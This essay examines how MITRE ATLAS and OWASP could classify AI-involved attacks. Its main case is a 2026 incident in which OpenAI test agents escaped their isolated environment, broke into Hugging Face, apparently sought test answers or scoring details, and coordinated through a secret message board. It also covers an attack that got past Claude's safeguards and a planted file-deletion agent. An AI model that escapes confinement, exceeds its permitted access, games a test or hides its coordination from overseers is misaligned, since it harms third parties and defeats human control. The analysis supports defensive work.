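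Some attacks both target AI systems and use them. The people who used Claude against 30 organisations first had to get past its safeguards, which was an attack on Claude. In the Amazon case from July 2025, someone added code to the company's coding assistant that was meant to launch an AI agent on the user's computer and tell it to delete files. A syntax error kept the code from running, but MITRE still records the case as an incident.

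Defenders may also learn less about an attacker from counting techniques once AI does the work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies a year of real attacks carried out with AI using ATT&CK. It challenges the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. A beginner with a capable agent might use 20 techniques without understanding any of them. Guru, Moix and Klein work at Anthropic, which is well placed to see misuse of Claude but sees less of attackers who use other models.

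### An attack that nobody ordered

In all these cases, a person wanted the attack to happen. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when agents running on them got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

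Accounts of the agents' aims differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, a research organisation that reviewed the events for OpenAI with Redwood Research, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

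Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that review covered only 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

This case is hard to describe in ATLAS because MITRE defines each of the 16 ATLAS tactics as something "the adversary" is doing. We can decide who the adversary was in three ways.

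Naming OpenAI as the adversary because it built and ran the agents would wrongly suggest that someone there decided to attack. OpenAI didn't want the attack, which also compromised part of its own research infrastructure.

Another possibility is that there was no adversary. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* treats the event as a problem of control over autonomous systems. That is a sensible way to work out who should have prevented it, but it doesn't help Hugging Face's security team, because they had a real intruder to find and remove.

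The most practical choice is to treat the agents as the adversary when labelling what they did. Getting into Hugging Face's systems is Initial Access whether a criminal or a program decided to do it, and it should set off the same alarm. Analysts don't need to settle whether an AI system can have intentions, because a tactic only has to identify what a step was for, and they can often work that out from what the agent did next.

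ATLAS's tactics are immediate goals rather than the motives behind them, so it also doesn't matter that ATLAS has no tactic for wanting to do well on a test. It has no tactics for human motives either, such as wanting to impress a rival group.

### Where the labels stop working

Some of what the agents did fits ATLAS badly, even if they count as the adversary. Fortune reports that they worked together through a secret message board. The obvious tactic is Command and Control, but it applies to an adversary who controls compromised systems. Agents sharing a message board may be cooperating as equals, with no controller and no compromised systems. An analyst would have to broaden the definition or leave the step unlabelled.

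The closest technique is probably Deploy AI Agent, in which an attacker launches an agent in the victim's environment. MITRE notes that the agent's autonomy "represents a loss of control for the adversary", so it had considered agents that don't do quite what their owner wants. But the owner in this entry is still an attacker, whereas OpenAI launched its agents in its own environment for a test.

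The defences differ too. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company plans stronger network protections, tighter confinement and better alerts, all of which would also help against a human intruder. It also plans to monitor the models' written reasoning and change how it trains them. Only someone who controls the attacking model can take these last two measures, so a catalogue written for the victims of attacks has little reason to list them.

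A case with no attacker is easier to classify under OWASP's list, because its entries are risks rather than attackers' goals. The Excessive Agency entry, for example, can apply to an agent that does damage by itself. That entry fits this case only partly, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and they got around the controls. The Rogue Agents entry in OWASP's separate list for agents is a closer fit.

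### How could MITRE record it?

ATLAS release 2026.07 has no case study of the break-in. Its newest entries date from 31 July, only ten days after OpenAI (2026) first disclosed what had happened and almost four weeks before the technical report. A later monthly release could include the break-in. One existing case study, AML.CS0065, mentions Hugging Face, but it describes an unrelated exercise in which researchers took over the names of deleted models.

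OWASP's Top 10 lists don't have entries for single events. The 2026 list for language-model applications came out in early August, probably too soon for the break-in to be among the incident records that influenced the ranking.

If MITRE writes a case study, it will have to label the event an "exercise" or an "incident". "Incident" is the better choice because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and the damage was real, even though the event began as a test run by OpenAI. The OpenClaw exercises also reached people who had not agreed to take part, but a researcher had decided how far those exercises would go.

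The field for the attacker's name is a bigger problem. "OpenAI" would be misleading, and the name of a model would leave out who was responsible for it. MITRE could add separate fields for the system that acted, the organisation that ran it and the task it had been given. The same fields would also work for the campaign against 30 organisations, in which the system was Claude, the operators were criminals or spies, and the task was the attack.
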